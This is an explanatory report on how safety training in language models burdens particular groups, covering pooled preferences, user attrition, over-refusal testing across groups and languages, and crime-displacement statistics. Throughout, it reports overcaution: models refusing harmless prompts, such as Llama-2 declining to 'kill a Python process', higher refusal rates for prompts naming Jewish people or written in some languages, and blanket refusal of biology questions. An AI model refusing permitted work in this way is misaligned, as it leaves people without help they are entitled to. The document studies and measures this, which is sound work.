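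Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, give a general threshold. Let m be the number of options, and take every pair of options that the groups rank differently. Let N be the smallest number of other options that one group places between the two members of such a pair. The pooled ranking is certain to match that group's ranking completely once its share of the data, p, is large enough:

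p > (m − 1) / (m + N)

In the example, m is 3, and N is 0 because the larger group ranks the warning directly above the light, so the threshold is two-thirds. At the apartment entrance, the residents supply about 95% of the data, enough for any list of up to 20 options. The theorem assumes that people choose consistently, so it describes the case where strong feelings help a small group least.

Lin and Brown also show that pooling can protect people. If every rater agrees on which actions are unsafe and cares most about avoiding them, the pooled reward model will rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. They tested this on simulated robots, with one group supplying ten times as much data as the others. The reward model kept the shared safety preference but gave too much weight to the largest group's other preferences. But exclusion often involves disagreement about what safety is. A resident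 may think the doorway is safe when it is empty, while someone sleeping there thinks it is safe because it is dry and well lit.

Pooling ratings can also leave a group with too little protection. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images alongside their prompts. The raters came in similar numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, as a company with a small budget might. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other raters would have passed. A company that averaged a few ratings from the general pool would probably have passed those images.

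These numbers overstate how often groups disagree in ordinary use, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked images that had divided earlier raters. The groups' scores also overlapped a great deal. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The researchers didn't know the backgrounds of the earlier raters, who were trained in safety policy, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained those raters' different verdicts.

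Developers who know which group each rater belongs to can look for outvoted groups in both safety labels and a separate reward model's rankings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits a model to each group's majority verdict and looks for rules missing from a model of the overall majority. Some of these rules were different descriptions of examples on which the groups agreed, so developers should also check that the groups' verdicts differ.

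Without that information, developers can use Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, which estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that the raters are divided by something the data doesn't record. In a test on Anthropic's dataset, the method detected the conflict between comparisons made for helpfulness and those made for harmlessness. Developers can't use it to learn which people disagree, or whether either side would suffer much if the other prevailed.

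### People who leave stop producing data

After the loudspeaker has driven the sleepers away, new clips from the doorway mostly show residents coming home. Someone studying these clips could reasonably conclude that the warnings no longer bother anyone. Similarly, a chatbot's users may stop asking after a few refusals.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, described this feedback mathematically. In each round, some of a group's users stay and new ones arrive:

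users next round = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

When a system makes more errors for one group, a smaller share of that group keeps using it, and developers then retrain it on data from the users who remain. For example, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups arrive every round, and the share of each group's users who leave equals the group's error rate. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. The second group then supplies less than 30% of the training data, although just as many of its members try the service.

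A system that starts out fair can become unfair. Suppose it must choose one number, one group wants −1, the other wants +1, and each person's error is the squared distance between the chosen number and the one they want. If the groups are the same size, 0 gives the lowest average error and treats both alike. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this balance is unstable if the share of users who stay shrinks exponentially with the error. If one group happens to reach 55% of users, the best choice moves 0.1 toward the number that group wants. More of its members stay, fewer of the others do, and its share rises to about 55.5% in the next round. This continues until the system serves almost only the larger group.

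In a simulation of a classifier, two groups started at the same size and with similar accuracy. Small random differences built up, and in most runs one group's accuracy dropped sharply after about 300 rounds of retraining. When the researchers instead trained the classifier to reduce the largest errors, its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

They also tested the idea with 1,000 responses from online workers, who retyped tweets using an autocomplete system. Some tweets were in African American English and others in standard American English, and the training data contained different proportions of each. For the African American English tweets, training that gave more weight to large errors raised the share of workers who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for the other tweets. The researchers assigned the tweets without regard to how the workers themselves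 wrote and simulated the later rounds from the survey answers, so the experiment didn't follow real speakers as they left.

A company might miss the problem because its average accuracy can rise as poorly served users leave. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) prove in *Evolutionary Prediction Games* that if a company never updates its model, and groups with more accurate results grow at the expense of the others, average accuracy never falls. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time for one group and 70% for another, and each group makes up half the users, the average is 80%. If the second group shrinks to a tenth of the users, the average rises to 88%, although the model is no better for anyone. A system may also treat all its current users equally well because it has already driven others away.

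This outcome isn't inevitable. Saig and Rosenfeld found that groups can survive together under ordinary conditions, such as when limited training data prevents developers from building a perfect model for the largest group. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) reports that equalising errors keeps groups in proportion if people leave because of errors, but fairness rules that equalise something else can make the imbalance worse.

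Groups that start out equal in size can also become unequal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommendation service in which new users tended to belong to whichever group was already more common, and one group ended up with 8.9% of the users.

Competition between companies lets a dissatisfied user go elsewhere, which may help that user but doesn't necessarily improve the service they left. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) study markets in which people sometimes choose a provider out of habit and sometimes because its model suits them best. They prove that in some possible markets where people choose out of habit at least half the time, a provider can end up with a model that fits its own customers perfectly but is arbitrarily bad for the public as a whole, even when a model that serves everyone well exists.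 One remedy they suggest is for the provider to learn from other providers' answers to people it never sees.

Most users who leave say nothing first. In Meta's heart data, a reply without a heart counted as zero, whether the user was content or had given up. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns against treating such silence as dislike, since a satisfied user may not bother to react. Users who do react tend to be very happy or very unhappy. In simulations reported in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), a plain average of their ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points from the true quality.

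None of these studies tracked people as they stopped using a real chatbot, so it is unclear how often this feedback occurs or how fast it works. A company can look for it by comparing how many people from each group stay, if its records include that information, and by contacting some of those who left.

### Telling the routes apart

A single system can have several of these problems. A chatbot might refuse questions that mention a religion because of its training data, and its religious users might then leave, which makes the refusals harder to notice. The checks below can help separate the causes.

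| Route | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody records the cost | Ratings stay high while outsiders report losses | Imagine that the loss doubles, and see whether any score would change |
| The group becomes a warning sign | The model refuses harmless prompts that name the group | Change only the name in the prompt |
| The reward model fits the group worse | More errors on the group's wording, even where everyone wants the same answer | Add examples of the group's writing and see whether the errors fall |
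| The group loses when judgments are pooled | A reward model trained on the group alone ranks replies differently | Add data from everyone in the same proportions and see whether the difference remains |
| People who leave stop producing data | The group's share of users falls while average scores rise | Recalculate the average with the original mix of users, and contact people who left |

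## Measuring the cost of safety training group by group

A developer may know how a model could come to burden a group without knowing how large the burden is. To measure it, somebody has to test the finished model with prompts and count both over-refusals and cases of harmful compliance.

### Designing the test

The tester takes the groups from the coverage comparison and decides how each will appear in the prompts. A prompt can be about a group, such as a question about Jewish holidays, or come from a group, such as the same question in Arabic. A model that refuses questions about Judaism burdens anyone curious about the subject as well as Jewish users, while one that handles Arabic badly mainly burdens people who write in Arabic.

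The prompts should match as closely as possible across groups. Suppose a landlord's chatbot helps tenants write notes to their neighbours. A tester could ask it for a note inviting the Muslim family upstairs to dinner, and another telling them to leave the country. The tester then replaces "Muslim" with "Baptist" or "Sikh" and leaves every other word alone. For each group, the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts the model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts it complies with. A model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate is informative alone.

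Researchers have published large sets of prompts for measuring over-refusal. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2024), has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts contain a word with a violent second meaning, such as the question about killing a Python process. Llama-2 refused to answer it, saying it couldn't help to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process". Other safe prompts use figurative language or ask about historical events. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, has about 80,000 benign prompts that sound toxic and 655 that are toxic. Its OR-Bench-Hard subset contains the benign prompts closest to the boundary between benign and toxic. Both sets mostly vary the topic of a prompt and not the group it mentions, so a tester who wants to compare groups has to add that variation, for example by translating the prompts.

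Interpreting a gap between groups also requires a baseline. If a chatbot gives worse answers in Thai than in English, its safety training may be the cause, or it may have already been worse at Thai. Comparing it with a version of the same model without the safety training helps to separate these explanations.

The last step is to check whether chance could have produced the gap. Suppose the chatbot refuses 20 of 200 harmless notes when the family is Muslim and 10 when it is Baptist. If five notes appear in both counts, the chatbot refused 15 only for the Muslim family and five only for the Baptist one. If the family's religion made no difference, each of those 20 notes would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time. An ordinary chi-square test on the two rates, which ignores the pairing, would give about 6%, so matching the prompts makes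 real differences easier to detect.

Testing many groups will turn up some false alarms. If a model treats 13 groups identically and the tester uses a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one apparent gap is 1 − 0.95^13, or about 49%. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, to compare how often two models produce rare kinds of disallowed content. It sets a 10% threshold and does not correct for the number of comparisons. That is reasonable when looking for possible problems, but a public claim that a model mistreats a group needs a stricter test.

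### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

Testers often have to use prompts that somebody else collected, and the share of toxic prompts may differ from group to group. A model can then refuse more prompts about one group only because more of them are toxic.

For example, suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 5% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. In the collection, 80% of the prompts about group A are toxic, but only 20% of those about group B. The overall refusal rates are:

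group A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%

group B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's rate as if every group had the same mix of prompts:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts × toxic share of the whole collection) + (refusal rate on its benign prompts × benign share of the whole collection)

If the whole collection is half toxic, both groups have a rate of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5%. The 51-point difference disappears, as it should, because the model treated the groups alike.

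The composition-adjusted refusal gap is the observed refusal rate minus the adjusted rate, so it is +25.5 points for group A and −25.5 for group B. Hasan and Biswas define it as the part of a group's refusal rate that comes from its mix of prompts, but in the caption to their results they treat a positive gap as a sign that the model over-protects the group. This is a misreading, because group A has a large positive gap but gets no special treatment. To compare groups, testers should use the adjusted rates.

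Even the overall refusal rates for each group can hide a difference. If the model refused 10% of the benign prompts about a group C and 85% of the toxic ones, group C's overall rate would also be 47.5%, although the model refuses more of the benign prompts about that group and fewer of the toxic ones. It is safer to report the rates for benign and toxic prompts separately as well.

### What the audit of 21 models found

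Hasan and Biswas gave each of 21 open-weight models about 340,000 English prompts. The prompts came from XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 machine-generated prompts about 13 groups, half of them toxic, and BOLD, a set of about 7,200 harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Two other language models sorted the answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. Because ToxiGen is evenly balanced, adjusting for the mix of prompts made little difference, and no gap in the published table exceeds 1.2 points.

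The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was near zero (r = −0.032, p = 0.89), but with only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The result also depends heavily on Airavata-7B, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.38, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply with fewer harmful ones. The audit shows that a model can do well or badly on both measures, but it doesn't rule out a moderate trade-off among more typical models.

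The table gives results for seven of the models. The last two columns show how much the over-refusal rate depends on the prompts.

| Model | OR-Bench: harmful compliance | OR-Bench: over-refusal | ToxiGen: over-refusal | XSTest: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% | 17.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
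| Qwen-1.5-7B | 4.3% | 0.9% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 1.6% |

Hasan and Biswas describe Llama as a cautious family and Qwen and DeepSeek as permissive ones. They conclude that these tendencies persist across generations and sizes, probably because each developer trains its models in a similar way. DeepSeek and the small Llama models fit this description, but Llama-3.3-70B refused very little, and Qwen-2.5-7B was about as resistant to harmful prompts as Llama-3-8B. The differences between families were also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). Developers choosing a model would do better to test it than to rely on its family's reputation.

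A single benchmark can understate how often a model refuses harmless prompts. Airavata rarely refused the harmless prompts in XSTest, but it refused half of those in ToxiGen.

Refusal rates varied by group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the benign ToxiGen prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% of all benign prompts. With thousands of prompts per group, gaps this large are very unlikely to be chance. However, ToxiGen uses different sentences for each group, so part of the gap may come from the subjects they raise. Chehbouni's team avoided this problem by changing only the group's name, and the much older models it tested still showed large gaps.

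The extra refusals did not protect Jewish people any better. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate for toxic prompts about them was 0.19%, one of its highest for any group, compared with 0.05% for those about LGBTQ people.

Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models in general protect disabled people poorly. Their own figures support this only for Airavata, which complied with 9.0% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 4.2% of toxic prompts overall. The other models had different weak points. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied least often with toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities (0.05%) and most often with those about Jewish people (0.59%). The Arabic-centred model Jais-7B complied most often with prompts attacking women.

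*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found unequal protection when it tested requests for harmful content about particular groups. The models refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim, and less often when the target was Christian. They also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men. A lower refusal rate means less protection for a group, because the models complied with more of the requests to attack it.

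### Automated judges

Seven million answers are too many for people to read, so researchers use language models to sort them. In the audit, the two judging models' rates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11%, and the other put it at 1.12%. They disagreed most about answers that open with a disclaimer and then give partial help. The 0.14-point difference between Jewish and LGBTQ people is small compared with this disagreement, so a different judge might well have ranked the groups differently.

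The audit includes a human check, but its reported results are inconsistent. One of the researchers read 50 XSTest answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. These counts add up to 88, but they should total at most 50, because the researcher could not agree with both judges on the same answer. Elsewhere, the audit reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which would leave no disagreements to check. Until somebody corrects this, the figures for over-refusal deserve much more trust than the figures for harmful compliance.

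A tester can reduce the problem by using judges from different developers and by having people read a random sample of answers for each group. Each group needs its own sample because a judge may make more mistakes on a dialect or subject it has rarely seen, and a single sample from the whole test would contain few answers about a small group.

### What safety training costs in other languages

A refusal is easy to count, but a model can also answer a question and leave out something useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure both kinds of loss. They compared each model with a version whose safety training they had disabled, and asked which gave the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt. They define the Safety Cost in a language L as a probability:

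Cost(L) = P(the version with safety training disabled gives the better answer | L)

At 50%, neither version has the advantage. The extra cost of using a language other than English is Cost(L) − Cost(English).

The researchers took 100 prompts from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, because ordinary requests rarely set off a model's safeguards. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. The table gives the average extra cost for the five languages, in percentage points.

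| Model | All pairs of answers | Pairs of similar length | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | not reported |

Only two of the four models had a clearly higher cost for people who use languages other than English, though Yoon and colleagues conclude that these people "consistently" bear a higher cost. Llama's cost was about the same in every language, and Qwen3's was highest in English. With 300 prompts per language, chance could produce a difference of up to about eight points between two languages. Gemma's cost was at least 16 points higher in every other language than in English, which is too large a difference for chance to explain.

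The second and third columns help rule out other explanations. Judges often prefer longer answers, and restricting the comparison to answers of similar length removed about 30% of the extra cost for Gemma and Qwen2.5. Disabling the safety training might also have damaged the models more in some languages than in others. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't trigger any safeguard. Qwen2.5's extra cost disappeared and so did most of Gemma's, so most of the extra cost seems to come from prompts that look risky.

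A group can benefit less than others from safety training without being worse off for it. The Gemma version with safety training disabled gave the better answer about 18% of the time in English and about 37% of the time in the other languages, so the safety-trained version still usually did better. Gemma's Korean speakers gained less from the safety-trained version than its English speakers did, but on average they weren't worse off than if they had used the version with safety training disabled.

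### Losses without a refusal

On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals explain most of the Safety Cost. Gemma refused 22% of these harmless prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese, and its Safety Cost rose from 24% to 54%. On XSTest, Gemma refused fewer prompts in Korean (11%) than in English (15%), yet its Safety Cost was higher in Korean (38%) than in English (21%). Someone who counted only refusals would have concluded that Gemma served Korean speakers slightly better.

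To see what the answers were missing, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasons behind the judge's preferences when both versions answered. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer gave more practical steps or covered more of the subject. Accuracy and clarity came next.

These losses vary a lot in importance. One prompt was about how to check that security cameras were working. Qwen2.5 listed ten checks, and the version with safety training disabled listed fourteen, including one for the alarm connection. The judge rated the longer list slightly better. Its five-point scale gives more weight to a clear win than to a narrow one, but it doesn't record what the user needed. Missing a step in a camera checklist matters less than missing one in instructions for giving a child medicine.

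### The double penalty

Yoon and colleagues argue that speakers of most of the languages face a double penalty, in which safety training protects them less and has greater drawbacks for them. They measure protection by how many fewer unsafe answers the finished model gives than the version with safety training disabled, using prompts designed to get round the safeguards.

By the published figures, about half of the pairs of a model and a non-English language meet this description, but often by a very small margin. The extra cost and the weaker protection mostly affected users of different models. Gemma had a high extra cost but protected every language almost equally. It gave unsafe answers to 5.4% of the harmful prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 8.3% in the other languages, differences that could be due to chance. Llama had a real gap in protection, with 7.9% unsafe answers in English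 and 16.2% in Vietnamese, but its extra cost in Vietnamese was under two points.

The researchers' measure of protection can also mislead. Qwen2.5 in Thai counts as a double penalty, although the finished model gave fewer unsafe answers in Thai (3.2%) than in English (6.7%). The version with safety training disabled was also safer in Thai, so the training had fewer unsafe answers to remove. People use only the finished model, so its own rate of unsafe answers better measures how well it protects them.

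### Checking the judge, the translations and the baseline

Yoon and colleagues asked one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to compare about 100 pairs of answers. Agreement with the automated judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.66 for English, 0.65 for Chinese and 0.63 for Korean. When the person and the judge both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time. These results are good support for the judge in those three languages, but nobody ran the same check for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. A second automated judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order, with slightly smaller gaps.

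A bad translation can make a harmless question sound strange or threatening, and the model's reaction would look like a cost of safety training. Korean and Chinese speakers rated 50 translated prompts in each language nearly 4.8 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning and about 4.3 for sounding natural. The researchers also translated answers in three languages back into English and had the judge compare them again, which hardly changed the average cost. These checks make it unlikely that translation caused the gaps. But English speakers wrote the original questions, so the translations can't show how a model handles topics that people ask about in Hanoi or Riyadh but not in Ohio.

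Disabling a finished model's safety training may not recreate the model that would have existed without that training. So the researchers trained two small versions of Qwen3 on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One version also learned from 20,000 additional ordinary instructions, and the other from 20,000 English safety-training examples. The Safety Cost of the second version was 58% in English and averaged 42% in the other languages. The released Qwen3 had shown the same pattern, at 57% and 48%. The researchers left Korean out because the small models wrote it badly.

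This is a useful check on the method, but it confirms the result only for Qwen3, where the cost is highest for English speakers. Nobody has retrained Gemma or Qwen2.5 in this way, so the evidence for their extra costs outside English comes only from the first method.

### When a low cost means an inactive safeguard

All the safety examples in the retrained model were in English, so it isn't surprising that its English answers changed the most. A safeguard that doesn't respond to Thai will refuse neither harmless nor harmful questions in Thai. Yoon and colleagues think this explains why the released Qwen3 had a lower cost outside English. The results for Chinese offer some support for this explanation. The released model's cost was almost as high in Chinese as in English, which the researchers attribute to its developer's heavy use of Chinese in safety training. In their own version, which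 had no Chinese safety data, the cost was 16 points lower in Chinese than in English.

The released model's unsafe answers fit the explanation less well. If its safeguards were inactive outside English, it should have given unsafe answers more often in other languages. It did in Korean (10.2%, against 6.7% in English), but the rate in Thai was the same as in English, and the rate in Chinese was lower.

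*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) provides stronger evidence of inactive safeguards. It measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately. In languages with little training data, the models often answered harmful requests and still answered harmless ones. Their internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, so they hadn't simply failed to understand the language.

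In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about people in English and none in Swahili. More than 60% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts that contained "Black person". Swahili speakers got better service on these prompts, but neutral prompts can't show whether the model classifies requests more accurately in Swahili or has weaker safeguards there. The same uncertainty applies to Google's Gemini, which refused none of the prompts in either language.

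The remedy is to run harmful prompts in every language as well as harmless ones. If a model rarely refuses harmless Swahili prompts and rarely complies with harmful ones, its low over-refusal rate is a good result, because the model is distinguishing between the two.

### The strongest current models

Leading models now refuse very few harmless prompts in their developers' own tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the over-refusal rate was 0% through the developer interface and 0.34% on the claude.ai website. The prompts covered 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. The website adds safety instructions to every conversation, which raised over-refusal slightly but cut the share of harmful requests that drew harmful answers from 5.3% to 0.5%. *Section 8*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos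 Preview, gives an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, with rates near zero in every language.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group. If a group wrote 1% of the prompts and received every refusal, an overall rate of 0.34% would mean that the model refused 34% of that group's harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the language figures limit how large such a gap could be among the seven tested languages. If each language had the same number of prompts and every refusal on the website had been in a single language, the rate in that language would have been about 2.4%. The figures set no such limit for religious groups, dialects or the many languages that Anthropic didn't test.

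Anthropic also ran these tests without the separate systems that monitor real users' conversations and block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. An earlier release, Claude Fable 5, had an over-refusal rate of 0.01% in the same kind of test. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The questions were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the extra safeguards probably account for most of the difference. Anthropic acknowledges that these safeguards block some harmless work, and says that Fable 5.1's cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. A biology student who wants to know how often Claude will refuse to help therefore needs a test of the model with its safeguards running.

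Independent results for less restricted models are more mixed. *How I Aligned Your Model*, an October 2026 paper on multilingual safety training, compares how often models refuse harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. For a model labelled Olmo-32B, refusal rates range from 1.1% in Chinese to 26.8% in Belarusian. The paper's text and table give different refusal rates for another model, GPT-OSS, so some of the labels may be wrong, but the gap between Chinese and Belarusian is large whichever model the column belongs to.

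### Rare refusals and small groups

As refusals become rarer, it gets harder to tell whether they are spread evenly across groups. *VISTA* (2026) covers six models that describe photographs of people. Two of them refused often, and both refused most for Asian people. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, refused 65% of the time for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, too rarely for the researchers to break the refusals down by type.

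Finding no refusals proves little if the test is small. XSTest has 25 prompts of each type. If a model refuses none of the 25, its true refusal rate for that type could still be as high as 11%. As a rule of thumb, zero refusals in n prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 prompts.

Comparing refusal rates between two groups takes more prompts than estimating the rate for one. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts from most users and 4% from one group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,100 prompts per group. If the rates are 0.3% and 0.6%, the tester needs about 7,800 per group. Using matched prompts, with one version for each group, reduces these numbers by an amount that depends on how often the model treats the two versions differently.

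Collecting enough ordinary conversations could take a long time. If a group writes 1% of a chatbot's harmless prompts, the developer would have to collect about 780,000 harmless prompts to get 7,800 from that group. Merging small groups gives a larger sample but can hide the gap, since a model that refuses questions about Sikh turbans may answer everything about Buddhism. It is usually quicker to ask members of the group to write prompts, including ones that a model has refused before. These prompts will exaggerate how often the group meets refusals in daily use, so the tester shouldn't report the result as an overall refusal rate. They can still show which harmless questions the model refuses, and a developer can start fixing those refusals without knowing exactly how common they are.

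## Checking whether harm was moved instead of reduced

A safety measure can look successful when it has only moved the harm elsewhere, which is called displacement. If the loudspeaker keeps thieves away from one apartment building and they go next door instead, the street is no safer. Thieves may also hear about the loudspeaker and avoid the whole street, which is called diffusion of benefit. Criminologists can test for both effects, and developers can adapt their methods to bans and refusal policies.

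### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to study burglary. It uses crime counts from three areas, before and after the measure starts. The target area receives the measure. The buffer area is where displaced crime would most likely go. The control area is out of the measure's reach and shows how crime was changing anyway. If A, B and C are the counts in the target, buffer and control areas, with 0 for before and 1 for after, then:

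WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Suppose crime in the target area falls from 100 to 70, crime in the buffer area rises from 80 to 90, and crime in the control area stays at 1,000. The numerator is 0.090 − 0.080 = 0.010, and the denominator is 0.070 − 0.100 = −0.030. The WDQ is therefore −0.33, so a third of the reduction was displaced.

A value between −1 and 0 means that some crime moved, but less than the measure prevented. A value below −1 means that the measure did more harm than good. A positive value indicates a diffusion of benefit. These interpretations apply only if crime in the target area fell relative to the control area.

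The control area can change the answer a great deal. If crime there had fallen from 1,000 to 900, the WDQ would be −0.9, because crime in the target area would probably have fallen somewhat without the measure, and crime in the buffer area rose when it should have fallen too. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a formula for the total net effect, which is the number of crimes prevented in the target and buffer areas together:

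total net effect = (A₀ × C₁/C₀ − A₁) + (B₀ × C₁/C₀ − B₁)

With a steady control area, this comes to 30 − 10 = 20 crimes prevented. With the falling one, it is only 2.

The WDQ is unreliable when crime in the target area hardly changes. In the winter of 2004–05, police in Camden, New Jersey, sent extra patrols into a small area for seven weeks. Violent crime there rose by 7.7%, about as much as in the rest of the city, but fell by 53.8% in the buffer area. The WDQ was −108.5, which looks like a very bad result. Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, call this a displacement effect, although violence in the buffer area had fallen. Their percentages fit a rise from 13 violent incidents to 14 in the target area, so the formula's denominator was almost zero. They also say that it makes little sense to look for displacement when the target area has not improved.

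### Choosing the buffer and the control

A guide for police from the US Justice Department's COPS Office gives three criteria for a buffer area: there is reason to expect crime to move there, it is about the right size, and no other crime programme is running in it. If the buffer area is too large, a few displaced burglaries will go unnoticed among the thousands that happen there anyway. If it is too small, displaced crime may end up in the control area, which would hide the displacement and make the target area look better by comparison.

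A buffer of equal width around the target area is easy to draw but often wrong. In Camden, Ratcliffe and Breen asked officers how far an offender would probably travel, then adjusted the boundary for a river, marshes and a park. They add that a buffer area need not touch the target area. For example, a dealer who leaves one housing project may cross an industrial district to reach another.

Crime can also change in ways that a map doesn't show. The COPS Office guide gives the example of a city that puts gates on its alleys to stop burglars from entering houses at the back. The burglars might start using front doors, break into shops or rob people in the street. To detect this, an analyst has to count those crimes as well.

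The control area should resemble the target area and follow the same trends, but be far enough away that the measure does not affect it.

### The weighted displacement difference

A WDQ of −0.33 could be the result of chance, and the quotient gives no indication of how likely that is. Wheeler, in *New paper*, recalls that Ratcliffe asked for a way to put confidence intervals around the WDQ. Wheeler's answer was "no, you can't". The result is a ratio, and its bottom line can be close to zero, as it was in Camden. Wheeler instead developed the weighted displacement difference (WDD), which only adds and subtracts. It needs a second control area, to match the buffer area:

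WDD = (change in target − change in its control) + (change in buffer − change in its control)

If crimes occur independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. Each count therefore also estimates its own variance, and the sum of all eight counts estimates the variance of the WDD.

Suppose that in the example the control for the target area stays at 100 crimes and the control for the buffer area stays at 80. The WDD is −30 + 10 = −20, the same 20 crimes prevented. The eight counts add up to 700, so the standard error is √700, or about 26, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 72 fewer crimes to 32 more. We therefore can't conclude from these data that the measure prevented any crime overall, let alone that exactly a third of the gain moved next door. If every count were ten times larger, the interval would run from 364 fewer crimes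 to 36 fewer, which would be good evidence of a reduction.

Small programmes often have this problem. Wheeler calculates that with about 100 crimes per area in each period, a measure has to prevent about 30 to provide even weak evidence that it works. With 20 crimes per area, it has to prevent 15. The true uncertainty is often larger, because one burglar may break into several houses in a night.

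The WDD also needs control areas with similar numbers of crimes. A control area with 1,000 crimes would work for the WDQ but not for the WDD, because a 5% fall there would be 50 crimes, more than the whole change in the target area.

Both statistics count all crimes equally unless the analyst weights them. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) discusses this extension. Suppose a measure prevents 30 burglaries but leads to 10 robberies nearby. The number of crimes falls by 20, but if a robbery does four times as much harm as a burglary, total harm rises by the equivalent of 10 burglaries.

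### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, cameras and better lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations that could have revealed displacement or diffusion of benefit. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall assessment, displacement to other places tended to be smaller than the gain. This is a good reason not to assume that shutting people out of a place always moves the harm elsewhere.

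The balance depends on the kind of displacement. The table's figures come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* and add up to 572 observations instead of 574.

| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Victim or object | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
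| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

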